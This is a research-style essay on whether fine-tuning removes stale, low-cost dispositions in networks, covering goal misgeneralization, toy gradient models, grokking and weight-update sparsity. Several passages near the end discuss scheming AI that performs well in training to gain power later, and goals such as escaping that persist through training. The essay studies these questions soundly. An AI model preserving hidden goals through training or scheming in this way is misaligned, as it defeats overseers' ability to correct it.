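# Does fine-tuning leave low-cost dispositions in place? The evidence from language models

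## The claim that cheap mistakes go uncorrected

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been trained. Developers use it to change how a network behaves, and it usually makes the changes they want. It may also leave older habits in place, including some that were useful at an earlier stage and now do almost no harm. One argument, which closely resembles an argument in economics, predicts that such habits will survive because a mistake that does little harm creates little pressure to correct it. Most of the evidence comes from language models, the networks that produce text.

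*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple case, a small agent trained on a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent collects keys and uses up one key for each chest it opens, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that hunted for keys and opened whatever chests it met on the way did well. When the experimenters put the trained agent into mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the corner of the screen.

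Suppose the designers now unlock all the chests and continue training. Keys no longer have a use, but picking up one just off the path takes only two extra steps. These matter only because reward counts for slightly less the later it comes. At a discount of 0.1 per cent a step, the detour reduces the value of the remaining reward by about 0.2 per cent. Langosco and colleagues did not test whether further training would remove the agent's tendency to collect keys. Their chests stayed locked, and they observed the agent in the new mazes without training it there.

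"Liking" is shorthand for two different things. A *disposition* is a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, whether or not the situation arises. A *stale valuation* is a value that a learner still places on something that was once a useful means and no longer is. Even a small agent can have a stale valuation without a disposition to act on it. In another game, CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues used agents with two parts: an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters made that wall permeable, the actor walked through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall. A test of an agent's behaviour therefore may not show what the agent values.

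### Near-rationality and menu costs

In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used the term *near-rationality* for keeping a slightly wrong decision rule because the loss from it is very small. They were interested in how this affects everyone else. When the money supply changes, each firm may lose almost nothing by leaving its wages and prices alone, but together such firms can cause a sizeable swing in employment.

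Mankiw (1985), in *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, reached a similar result with firms that optimise fully but must pay to change their prices. His firm is a monopolist that sets its price in advance, based on a forecast of demand. Demand turns out lower than forecast, so the price is too high. Changing it requires printing new catalogues and informing the sales staff, and economists call this expense a *menu cost*. The firm cuts its price only if the extra profit exceeds that cost.

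The extra profit is small because profit is flat near its peak. Let *d* be the distance between the rule in use and the best rule. At the best rule the slope of the payoff is zero, so for small *d* the loss depends on the square of the distance: it is about *kd*²/2, where *k* measures how sharply the payoff curves. With a fixed cost *c* of changing the rule, the change is worth making only when *kd*²/2 is greater than *c*. The rule stays put as long as

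|*d*| < √(2*c*/*k*).

This interval is the *inaction band*. With *k* = 1 and an adjustment cost of *c* = 0.005, it extends 0.1 on either side of the optimum. A rule that is off by 0.05 loses 0.00125, a quarter of *c*, so it stays. A rule that is off by 0.2 loses 0.02, four times *c*, so it is changed. Because the band's width depends on the square root of *c*, dividing *c* by a hundred only divides the width by ten. A very small *c* can therefore leave moderate errors uncorrected.

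A pricing mistake that barely hurts the firm can hurt others much more. A monopolist's price is too high for society even before demand falls, so Mankiw finds that society's gain from a price cut is proportional to the error, while the firm's own gain is proportional to its square. For a 1 per cent fall in demand, he puts the social gain at 23 times the private one if the price elasticity of demand is ten, and at more than 200 times if it is two. Small mistakes in training are worth caring about for a similar reason. Training responds only to the measure it optimises, and a habit that barely affects that measure may matter a good deal to the people who later use the model.

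The argument is weaker when a mistake persists over many periods, both in economics and in training. *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles* (Nath and Stretcher, 2005) extends Mankiw's model to many periods and finds that when firms expect a shock to be permanent, it may take "relatively large" menu costs to keep them from changing prices. The arithmetic above suggests why. A firm pays the menu cost once, but it loses money in every period that its price is wrong. If it loses 0.00125 a period, its losses equal a menu cost of 0.005 after four periods. By comparison, a training run can last for thousands of steps.

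### What training does to a network

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using numerical weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training uses a *loss*, a single number that falls as the outputs get closer to what the designers want. When the designers use rewards, a lower loss means a higher expected reward. The *gradient* gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the calculation on new examples. There is no fixed penalty for changing a weight, so even a weak gradient moves the weights a little, and the inaction band does not carry over directly to training.

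Developers train language models in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Some developers add *midtraining*, which continues training on documents before any fine-tuning on conversations. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. *Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning* raises the probability of outputs that earn reward, which may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Researchers with modest budgets often fine-tune with *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and learns a small low-rank addition to them, described by far fewer numbers than the weights it modifies.

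### The four premises

Call the *loss impact* of a disposition the amount by which the training loss would fall if training corrected it. The claim that cheap mistakes go uncorrected then has four parts:

1. A stale valuation can have little loss impact.
2. Little loss impact means little corrective pressure.
3. Little pressure means that the underlying machinery stays.
4. What stays can show itself again.

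The first premise is easy to accept for the agent with the unlocked chests, because each detour to a key adds only two steps in the maze. This is a simpler reason for a small loss than the firm's. Mankiw's firm is near the flat top of its profit curve, so halving its error cuts the loss to a quarter. The agent loses about the same amount on each detour, so halving the number of detours only halves its loss.

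A mistake can also barely lower the average training score because it rarely has a chance to occur. The share of training examples in which a disposition can affect the output is its *exposure*, and low exposure can hide an error that is serious whenever it does occur. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem to this effect. It considers an agent with a true goal and a proxy goal that leads to the same behaviour in most training levels. The reward is scaled to be at most 1 in any level, and α is the share of training levels in which the two goals conflict. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each conflicting one, so its average shortfall is at most α. Real training never quite reaches the optimum. If it can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible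 score, and α is no larger than ε, then it can stop at an agent that pursues the proxy.

With α at 0.01, such an agent gives up at most a hundredth of the attainable reward in training. If it then meets only conflicting levels, and can lose more than 0.5 in each, its average shortfall can exceed 0.5. The tolerance ε plays much the same role as Mankiw's menu cost, but it represents the imperfection of training rather than an expense. The theorem shows that such an agent is possible, but not whether training would produce one.

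Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues indicate that training often leaves mistakes uncorrected when they lose little reward. They trained agents on mixtures of two kinds of Keys and Chests maze. One had 3 keys and 10 chests, which makes hunting for keys nearly the right policy, and the other had 10 keys and 3 chests, which mostly makes it the wrong one. With the standard method, which draws mazes from a fixed mixture, agents kept collecting too many keys until the second kind made up about 10 per cent of the training mazes. The threshold differs between games. In a game where a mouse must reach a piece of cheese that usually sits on a dish, about 1 per cent of conflicting levels, with the cheese away from the dish, was enough to teach the agent to go for the cheese. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement with 2 per cent of conflicting levels. Much longer training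 also made the agents in the cheese-and-dish game slightly more robust, as one would expect if a weak pressure accumulates.

These agents learned from scratch on a mixture that stayed the same throughout, so their error was never a fully correct behavior that later became outdated. The results are therefore evidence about whether a mistake can form when training penalizes it only slightly, and only indirect evidence about whether later training removes such a mistake.

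Slightly valuing a means as an end can also cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. An agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, and reaches a goal state with a large reward *M*, then returns to the common state for another long wait. Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives the intermediate state, which is only a means to the goal, a reward of *M*/20. If the wait lasts about a hundred steps, repeated trips to the goal yield roughly *M* per hundred steps, while staying in the intermediate state yields 5*M*. An agent that maximises the faulty reward therefore stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst result the example allows.

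Marklund and colleagues study an error in the reward function, which the agent then optimises fully, whereas a stale valuation is left over in an agent whose reward is correct. Their example still restricts the first premise, because a small valuation of a means does little harm in some environments and severe harm in others. Its small effect on the loss depends on the particular training data. Training on different data may push hard against the same valuation, and if the setting changes after training has ended, the valuation may do heavy damage.

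The analogy with firms is less helpful for the second and third premises. A firm that leaves its price alone keeps the same price, but a network's weights change during fine-tuning as it learns other things, and the same weights may serve both the old disposition and the new task. A valuation could therefore disappear by accident, even if training put no pressure on it. Training could also correct the behaviour thoroughly while leaving most of what produced it intact. Anyone who accepts the first two premises still needs evidence about what happens inside the network.

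The fourth premise needs separate evidence, because machinery that is never activated would matter little in practice. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to testing it with a trained agent's goals. They trained agents for 3 million steps to reach an object of a fixed colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained copies of those agents for another 3 million steps with a different object as the goal, producing 96 agents trained in two stages. Finally, they placed pairs of objects in new mazes, including objects the agents had never encountered, and recorded which one each agent reached first.

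The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object, fitted on part of the data, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Averaging the scores over objects that shared a colour or a shape showed that values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. Old values also affected new learning. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new goal's other feature ended up with much less value than it would otherwise have had.

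This evidence supports the third and fourth premises, but it has two gaps. First, the old objects were absent from the second stage, so a preference for them could not hurt performance there. The experiment therefore does not show whether a preference that hurts performance slightly would also persist. Second, the agents learned to seek objects such as the red cross as ends in themselves, not as a means to something else, the way keys are a means to opening chests.

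### Why the evidence comes from language models

A direct test would train an agent on locked chests, unlock them, vary the penalty for picking up a key, and track the agent's behaviour as training continued. Language models fit the question less exactly, but researchers know much more about them, largely for practical reasons. Developers normally train these models in stages, so later training already builds on earlier dispositions. Researchers can give the same prompts to saved copies of a model from before, during and after fine-tuning, and can measure how probable a response is even when the model does not produce it. They can also install a disposition deliberately, so they know what to look for and when it arose. They can then compare that model with one that never had the disposition. If the first model relearns the disposition much faster than the second learns it, some of it was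 still there.

These methods measure tendencies to produce certain text, such as refusing a dangerous request or answering in a particular way when a trigger phrase appears. Few of these tendencies began as a means to something that training rewarded, and experimenters seldom report how much a tendency adds to training loss while the model is being fine-tuned on something else.

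## What low loss impact means, and when it protects a disposition

A disposition can have a low loss impact for three different reasons, and how long it lasts depends on which of them applies.

The disposition may be *unexposed*, meaning the situation that brings it out never occurs in the training data. In Brown and Young's second stage of training, for example, a preference for the old objects is unexposed. The loss does not depend on such a disposition, so its direct gradient is zero, though it can still change by accident as the network learns other things.

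The disposition may be *near-optimal*, meaning that the situation does occur and the network's response to it is slightly off. For example, a language model might write replies a little longer than the ideal. Close to the best length, the loss grows with the square of the error, as lost profit does for Mankiw's firm.

A disposition may also be *masked*. The situation occurs and the old behaviour would raise the loss there, but the network almost never produces it, usually because something it learned later overrides the old tendency. For example, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may still comply with one in ten thousand. Correcting that rare lapse would barely lower the average loss, even if the mechanism for complying is intact.

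The argument that mistakes go uncorrected if they add little to the loss treats all of these alike. A toy model with one adjustable number is enough to distinguish them.

### How quickly gradient descent corrects an error

As before, let *d* be the distance between the network's current behaviour and the best behaviour, and let *k* measure how sharply the loss curves. Let *p* be the exposure. Averaged over all training examples, the error adds

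*L* = *pkd*²/2

to the loss. The gradient is the slope of this expression, *pkd*. Gradient descent with step size *η* moves *d* against the slope, which leaves

*d* − *ηpkd* = (1 − *ηpk*)*d*.

Each step removes the same fraction of the remaining error, so the error halves about every 0.69/(*ηpk*) steps. With *η* = 0.01 and *k* = 1, the error halves about every 69 steps if every training example exposes the disposition (*p* = 1). If only one example in a thousand does (*p* = 0.001), the error halves about every 69,000 steps, and about 90 per cent of it remains after 10,000 steps.

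Gradient descent therefore has no inaction band. Mankiw's firm, with a menu cost of 0.005, never corrects an error of 0.05, whereas gradient descent at full exposure halves that error every 69 steps. Low loss impact slows the correction but does not stop it. A short run can still appear to have an inaction band, because at least half of any error survives *T* steps if *pk* is below about 0.69/(*ηT*), which is 0.007 for the run of 10,000 steps. But that cutoff falls as training continues, while the menu cost is fixed.

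The half-life does not depend on the size of the error, because a smaller error produces a weaker gradient but also needs a smaller correction. Suppose every example exposes one disposition, which is off by 0.1, and one example in a hundred exposes another, which is off by 1. Both add 0.005 to the loss, but the first error halves in 69 steps and the second takes about 6,900.

This weakens the second premise, that little loss impact means little corrective pressure. A small loss impact does mean a small gradient, but it does not determine how long a disposition lasts. In this model, rare exposure or a flat loss protects a disposition by making *k* small, but closeness to the optimum alone does not. In a real network, a disposition depends on many weights, and the loss may be steep in some directions and almost flat in others, so *k* can be very small even for a disposition that comes up often.

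### Habits that almost always or almost never appear

The agent that still collects keys after the chests have been unlocked needs a different calculation, because each detour costs about the same. Suppose it takes the detour with probability *π*, and each detour costs *c*. The average loss is *pcπ*. Networks usually set such a probability through its log-odds, the logarithm of *π*/(1 − *π*), and the gradient with respect to the log-odds is

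*pcπ*(1 − *π*).

This is largest when the agent takes the detour half the time, and it vanishes when the agent almost always or almost never does.

With *p* = *c* = 1 and *η* = 0.01, reducing the habit from 99 per cent to 50 per cent takes about 11,000 steps. Reducing it from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent takes about 10,000, and the next halving takes 20,000. Each halving here takes about twice as long as the last, whereas in the quadratic model they all take equally long. A masked disposition therefore gets harder to eliminate as it becomes rarer.

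These times also depend on the cost *c*. If the remaining reward is worth 1, *c* is about 0.002 for a two-step detour, and all these times become 500 times longer. The fall from 99 to 50 per cent would take more than five million steps. RL systems often rescale rewards before computing the gradient, so the ratio is more informative than the number of steps.

RL also learns from outputs the model produces. If 1 per cent of prompts could bring out a habit, and the model shows it on 0.1 per cent of those, the habit appears in one response in 100,000. A run that samples fewer responses than that may never penalise it.

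Supervised fine-tuning differs from RL because the training examples show the right response whether or not the model would have produced it. The loss is the negative logarithm of 1 − *π*, and the gradient is *pπ*. This gradient still fades as the habit becomes rare, but it is strongest when the habit is nearly universal. At *π* = 0.99 it is a hundred times the RL gradient for *c* = 1. It also doesn't depend on *c*, since SFT penalises any departure from the example, however harmless. A habit that loses almost no reward under RL can therefore incur a large loss under SFT if the examples contradict it.

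A small extension of the model shows how training can mask a habit while leaving most of the old tendency in place. Let the log-odds of the habit be the sum of an old tendency and a newly learned override. The loss depends only on the sum, so both parts stop changing once the habit is rare. Suppose training reduces the habit's frequency from 95 per cent to 1 per cent, and the override changes nine times as fast as the old tendency. The override then accounts for nine-tenths of the shift in log-odds. If the override fails to operate in some situation, the old tendency alone would still produce the habit about 90 per cent of the time.

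### What can hold a disposition in place

Correction can stop short if something pulls the network back towards its starting point. Suppose training adds a penalty of *β*(*d* − *d*₀)²/2, where *d*₀ is the error at the start and *β* sets the strength of the pull. The two forces balance when *pkd* equals *β*(*d*₀ − *d*), so the error comes to rest at

*βd*₀/(*pk* + *β*).

The table gives the results for *η* = 0.01 and *k* = 1, first without the pull and then with *β* = 0.01.

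| Exposure *p* | Half-life without a pull | Error left after 10,000 steps without a pull | Error left at rest with *β* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 steps | almost none | 1% |
| 0.1 | 690 steps | 0.005% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 6,900 steps | 37% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 69,000 steps | 90% | 91% |
| 0 | no correction | 100% | 100% |

At an exposure of 0.001, the last two columns are almost equal, but longer training would separate them. Ten times as much training without the pull would cut the remaining error to 37 per cent of its original size, whereas the error with the pull stays at 91 per cent however long training lasts.

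In RL fine-tuning, developers often penalise changes in the model's outputs instead of changes in its weights. They compute this penalty on the same examples as the reward, so exposure multiplies both and cancels out. The penalty is commonly the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. With that penalty, if a habit lowers the reward by *c*, its log-odds settle *c*/*β* below their starting value. With *β* = 0.01 again, a habit that the model initially follows 95 per cent of the time settles at 94 per cent if it lowers the reward by 0.002, and at 11 per cent if it lowers the reward by 0.05.

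Here, low loss impact protects a habit indefinitely, even one that appears in every training example. This is the closest counterpart to the menu cost, although it reduces small corrections smoothly instead of blocking them. The claim about mistakes with low loss impact therefore depends partly on a setting that developers choose.

### What can wear it away

*Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In its usual form, it multiplies each weight by 1 − *ηλ*, where *η* is the step size and *λ* sets the strength of the decay. It therefore erodes even an unexposed disposition unless other learning keeps the same weights large. Fine-tuning usually has too small a step size and too few steps for this to matter. With a step size of 0.00002 and *λ* = 0.01, a weight that receives no gradient takes about 3.5 million steps to halve, and a run of 10,000 steps shrinks it by 0.2 per cent.

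With LoRA, weight decay has the opposite effect. It shrinks only the learned addition, which pulls the model back towards its state before fine-tuning, including its old dispositions.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also weaken the protection that a low loss impact gives. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's average recent gradient by the root mean square of its recent gradients. If a weight's gradient is constant, Adam moves the weight by about the learning rate, *η*, at each step, however small the gradient is. Suppose instead that a weight serves only one disposition, and that only one step in a thousand produces a gradient for it. Compared with a weight that receives the same gradient at every step, its average gradient is 1/1000 as large, but its root mean square is about 1/32 as large. Adam therefore moves it about 1/32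 as fast, whereas plain gradient descent would move it 1/1000 as fast.

When other tasks also use a weight, their gradients dominate the typical gradient size that Adam divides by, so a small gradient from the disposition adds little to each step. Adam therefore corrects errors with low loss impact fastest when no other task uses the weights that produce them. Low-precision arithmetic may also round very small weight changes to zero.

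### Weight decay in grokking experiments

Stronger weight decay can remove structure that has almost no effect on the loss. The best-understood example comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network used for language, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network quickly memorised the 30 per cent of possible pairs it was trained on but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

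Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the final network adds. It converts the numbers to rotations around a circle, using just five frequencies, and combines the rotations. This let them track memorisation and the rotation method separately, by deleting either those frequencies or everything else from the outputs of saved copies of the network. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it developed the rotation method while its losses on the training and test pairs stayed flat. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, in a phase they call cleanup, the weights shrank sharply and the network lost its memorised answers.

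By then the network could get the training pairs right without the memorised answers, so removing those answers had little effect on the loss. Storing them made the weights larger, so weight decay removed them. In runs without weight decay or a substitute for it, the network never generalised. Randomly switching off neurons during training worked as a substitute, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

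The settings were very different from those of ordinary fine-tuning. With a step size of 0.001 and *λ* = 1, a weight that receives no gradient halves about every 690 steps, 5,000 times faster than in the fine-tuning example above. Each pass was a single step, so the cleanup phase lasted 4,600 steps, enough to shrink such a weight by 99 per cent. With the fine-tuning settings, this would take 23 million steps.

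Even this cleanup was incomplete. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five frequencies from the final network's outputs, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The removed part, whether old memorisation or noise, had slightly increased the loss, yet it had survived 40,000 steps.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports that networks that learned other algebraic operations also lost their memorised answers. In one run, the general method took much longer to form, from about pass 2,200 to pass 87,000.

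Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer a theory of which structure weight decay removes in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They define a *circuit* as an internal mechanism that turns inputs into outputs, and call one circuit more efficient than another if it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, weight decay shifts weight towards the more efficient one. Memorising becomes less efficient with each additional example, whereas a general method works for new examples without any change. Above some critical amount of data, weight decay should therefore favour the general method.

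The theory also implies that the process can run backwards, and Varma and colleagues confirmed this. They took a network that had already generalised and continued training it on a much smaller dataset. It returned to memorising, and its accuracy on the test examples fell. The general circuit had made no errors on the smaller dataset, so there were none for training to correct. It disappeared because memorising a few examples required smaller weights. A circuit's survival can depend on what else could do the same job, as well as on its own effect on the loss.

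Very strong weight decay can destroy a solution without replacing it. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) describes networks trained with *λ* = 20 whose accuracy on both training and test data fell back to random guessing as their weights shrank towards zero. This seemed to happen only to networks that had generalised rather than merely memorised. According to the paper, the decline would level off under plain gradient descent once the gradient balanced the decay.

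These networks make it hard to argue that training always leaves harmless structure in place. They are weaker evidence about unexposed dispositions in language models, because the memorised answers were active on the training examples, where they overlapped with a better method, and because weight decay had thousands of times more effect than in a typical fine-tuning run.

### Whether goals freeze

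People who discuss AI alignment online have argued about the same question using the example of a boat-racing game. Suppose an agent has a habit of steering in circles in a lagoon, and training rewards it only for winning the race. One side held that the circuit behind the habit stays in the weights unless training disconnects or overwrites it. The other replied that the circles would vary in size and the agent would win faster when it made smaller ones, so training would shrink them until it stopped making them. The counterargument was that this would be true in the limit, but real training never reaches that limit.

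In the toy model, both sides can be right, depending on the numbers. An exposed habit shrinks, but it may still be nearly intact when a 10,000-step run ends. A further complication in RL, also raised in the debate, is that the agent's behaviour affects which situations it meets. A boat that circles forever never reaches the finish, so it never earns the reward that would favour a different course. Exposure therefore depends partly on the habit, and a bad enough habit can persist because it keeps the agent away from anything better.

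*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk to AI safety researchers, gives a different account of old goals. An agent first learns rough proxies for what training rewards, such as heading for the right-hand side of the screen, where the coin usually is. Later it develops a circuit that represents the real target. Because this circuit performs much better, the old proxies "die out" and the agent gradually comes to rely on the new circuit alone. This is plausible as a description of behaviour, but the circuits behind the old proxies may last longer, because the gradient against them fades as the new circuit takes over. Removing them fully may require something else, such as strong weight decay.

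The talk also argues that improving a proxy brings diminishing returns, so gradient descent will put resources into understanding the world too. This comparison with a budget can mislead because, in the toy model, reducing one error doesn't slow the reduction of another unless both depend on the same weights. A proxy can keep improving, even when little gain remains, while the network learns something more valuable.

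The strongest claim that goals stay fixed is the *crystallization hypothesis*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. The hypothesis holds that once a system starts seeking reward only as a means to some other goal, its goals basically stop changing. The argument models a mind as a slot that holds the goal and an engine that pursues it. On this picture, if the goal already leads the system to seek as much reward as possible, a different goal would not earn more reward, so training can improve only the engine.

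Carlsmith doubts that the slot and the engine would be so separate. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to spend on good causes. As the altruist works, a machine adjusts their brain, reinforcing whatever led to better stacking than expected and weakening whatever led to worse. On the crystallization hypothesis, the altruist can keep their values by stacking as well as possible. Carlsmith finds it more plausible that they would come to love good brickwork and feel revulsion at badly placed bricks. The impulses and patterns of attention that make someone good at stacking are also part of what makes them care about it, so the machine could hardly change one without changing the other.

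Carlsmith is less sure how large the changes would be. In another of his examples, an animal rights activist attached to the same kind of machine works at a factory farm for decades to earn money for the cause. He suspects the activist would become less sensitive to the animals nearby but might still care enough to donate the money. He expects larger changes where training pushes hard for the last bit of reward. A scheming system puts effort into planning and watching for opportunities, and under such pressure training might favour a system that saves that effort.

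Even if the slot is perfectly separate, the goal in it could still change, a problem Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace. Many different goals would give a system the same reason to seek reward in training. Training could turn a system that wants to escape and make paperclips into one that wants to escape and make staples, with no loss of reward. Because the content of the goal no longer affects performance, it can "float around" or shift under influences such as weight decay.

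In the toy model, this happens when *pk* is zero. No gradient corrects the error or holds it in place, so the effect of a random push of any size lasts until another push undoes it. Small random pushes add up slowly, since a hundred times as many move the value only about ten times as far.

An outdated valuation of keys involves no scheming, but both objections apply to it. The features that help an agent spot a key in a maze may also help it spot a chest, so training it to reach chests faster could change how it responds to keys. This depends on how many weights further training changes, how much it changes them, and whether the old valuation relies on those weights.

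## How much of the network fine-tuning changes

A count of the weights that fine-tuning changes, even an accurate one, is a poor guide to which dispositions a model still has. If fine-tuning altered only a small part of a network, old dispositions might survive because training never reached them. In 2025 researchers reported that RL fine-tuning leaves most weights numerically unchanged, which seemed to support this idea, but later work traced much of the effect to how computers round numbers.

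### Four meanings of "a small change"

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Fine-tuning adds some change to each matrix, and researchers call that change small in four different senses:

- It is *sparse* if most weights keep their old values. *Update sparsity* is the share of weights that do, at a stated precision.
- It has *low rank* if a few simple patterns generate it. A rank-one change multiplies one list of row factors by one list of column factors. For a matrix of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, that takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million.
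- It is small in *size* if the changes are small compared with the weights themselves.
- It is small in *effect* if the model's outputs barely differ from before.

The number of weights that change does not determine the rank of the change or its effect on the network's outputs. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, adding 0.001 to every weight alters a million weights, but the change has rank one. Adding 0.001 only along the diagonal alters 1,000 weights, and that change has rank 1,000, the highest possible. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, can change thousands of weights substantially without affecting any output.

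### The finding that RL leaves most weights alone

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of publicly released models before and after RL. They covered seven training algorithms, including some, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse responses. The weights were stored in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit number format, and the researchers counted a weight as unchanged if its values before and after RL differed by no more than 0.00001.

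By this measure, RL left between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged. The figure was 86 per cent even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that went through more than 8,000 steps of RL straight after pretraining. SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

The altered weights were spread across the network, with a similar share in nearly every matrix. Only the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale signals inside the network, stayed almost entirely fixed. The changes were sparse but nearly full rank, with an average rank of more than 99 per cent of the maximum.

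Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the unchanged weights mattered to training. They retrained the original model with the same data and settings, but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps of reasoning. The restricted runs scored slightly higher than the full ones, with 41.9 against 40.3 on a set of reasoning tests for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 on mathematics problems for PRIME. About 94.0 per cent of the final weights matched those of the full run for DPO, and 90.5 per cent did for PRIME.

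Much of that match is automatic, because the frozen weights had not changed in the full run either. If the restricted runs froze about three-quarters of the weights, as the released models suggest, roughly three-quarters of the trainable weights matched for DPO and about 60 per cent for PRIME. All the weights matched at a looser tolerance of 0.0001, but this may be partly because neither run moved far from their common starting point. The learning rate was at most 0.0000005, and Adam typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, so a weight would need some 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001. The test scores are better evidence that the frozen weights did not need to be trained.

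According to Mukherjee and colleagues, RL updates are sparse mainly because the training text resembles what the model would already write. When they fine-tuned a model by SFT on its own successful answers, 91.2 per cent of its weights stayed the same. DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7 per cent unchanged. Removing the penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to the original model's lowered the share of unchanged weights only from 69.8 to 68.8 per cent.

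Whether fine-tuning changes most weights therefore doesn't depend only on whether it uses RL or SFT. But ordinary SFT, which trains on responses written by people or other models, does change most weights. Developers do much of their safety training this way, including teaching models to refuse dangerous requests. An argument that old dispositions survive because training leaves most weights unchanged would not apply to that stage.

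Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, reports very similar results, but it should not count as an independent replication. It tests the same conjecture on the same two methods, uses the same model families and gives the same breakdown for PRIME, with 72 per cent of weights untouched, 8 per cent changed and then restored, and 20 per cent altered.

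### A better measure of unchanged weights

A fixed tolerance works poorly for detecting changes to bfloat16 weights. The format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so the gap between adjacent numbers grows with their size. The gap is about 0.00006 near 0.01 and about 0.000008 near 0.001. A tolerance of 0.00001 therefore catches every change to a weight of 0.01 but misses the smallest possible change to a weight of 0.001.

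Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a tolerance proportional to the weight, which in effect tests whether its stored values before and after training are identical. On a different and mostly newer set of models, they found that 36 to 92 per cent of weights were unchanged after RL, and 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after SFT. They also found that RL alters small weights more often than chance would predict, and a fixed tolerance can miss changes to those weights.

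The choice of measure can greatly affect the unchanged share reported for a single model. With the fixed tolerance, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, put the share for DeepScaleR, a small mathematics model, at 77.4 per cent, whereas Zhu and colleagues put it at 53.8 per cent. In an appendix by Mukherjee and colleagues, a much stricter tolerance lowers their highest figure from 96.0 to 71.8 per cent, and the figure for a mathematics model trained with the RL algorithm PPO from 80.8 to 52.5 per cent.

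The contrast between RL and SFT remains after the correction, though there are exceptions. The fairest comparison in Zhu and colleagues is between two copies of the same 14-billion-weight model, one trained by SFT and the other by RL to similar performance in mathematics. SFT left 18.8 per cent of the weights unchanged and RL left 68.3 per cent. But Wu and colleagues list one model with 60.4 per cent of its weights unchanged after SFT, and another with only 46.5 per cent unchanged after RL.

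### What rounding hides

When a weight looks unchanged after fine-tuning, it is usually because rounding hides the update, not because training produced none.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems. At each step, about 99 per cent of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99 per cent of the bfloat16 values did not change. In standard training, the optimiser updates a 32-bit *master copy* of each weight, and the network computes with a bfloat16 copy rounded from it. An update to a weight *w* usually leaves the rounded copy unchanged if it is smaller than roughly |*w*|/256.

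For a weight of 0.01, that threshold is about 0.00004. At the learning rate used here, 0.000003, a typical Adam step is about a thirteenth of that. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that 95 to 98 per cent of the weights in their models are too large for one typical step to show.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the same effect during RL on a 30-billion-weight model, in four number formats:

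| Number format | Weights changed by one update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 0.07% |

Only 0.54 per cent of the weights in the 32-bit master copy stayed the same, compared with 99.4 per cent in bfloat16. The bfloat16 figure is consistent with the 36 to 92 per cent that Zhu and colleagues report, because it describes a single update and theirs describe a whole training run.

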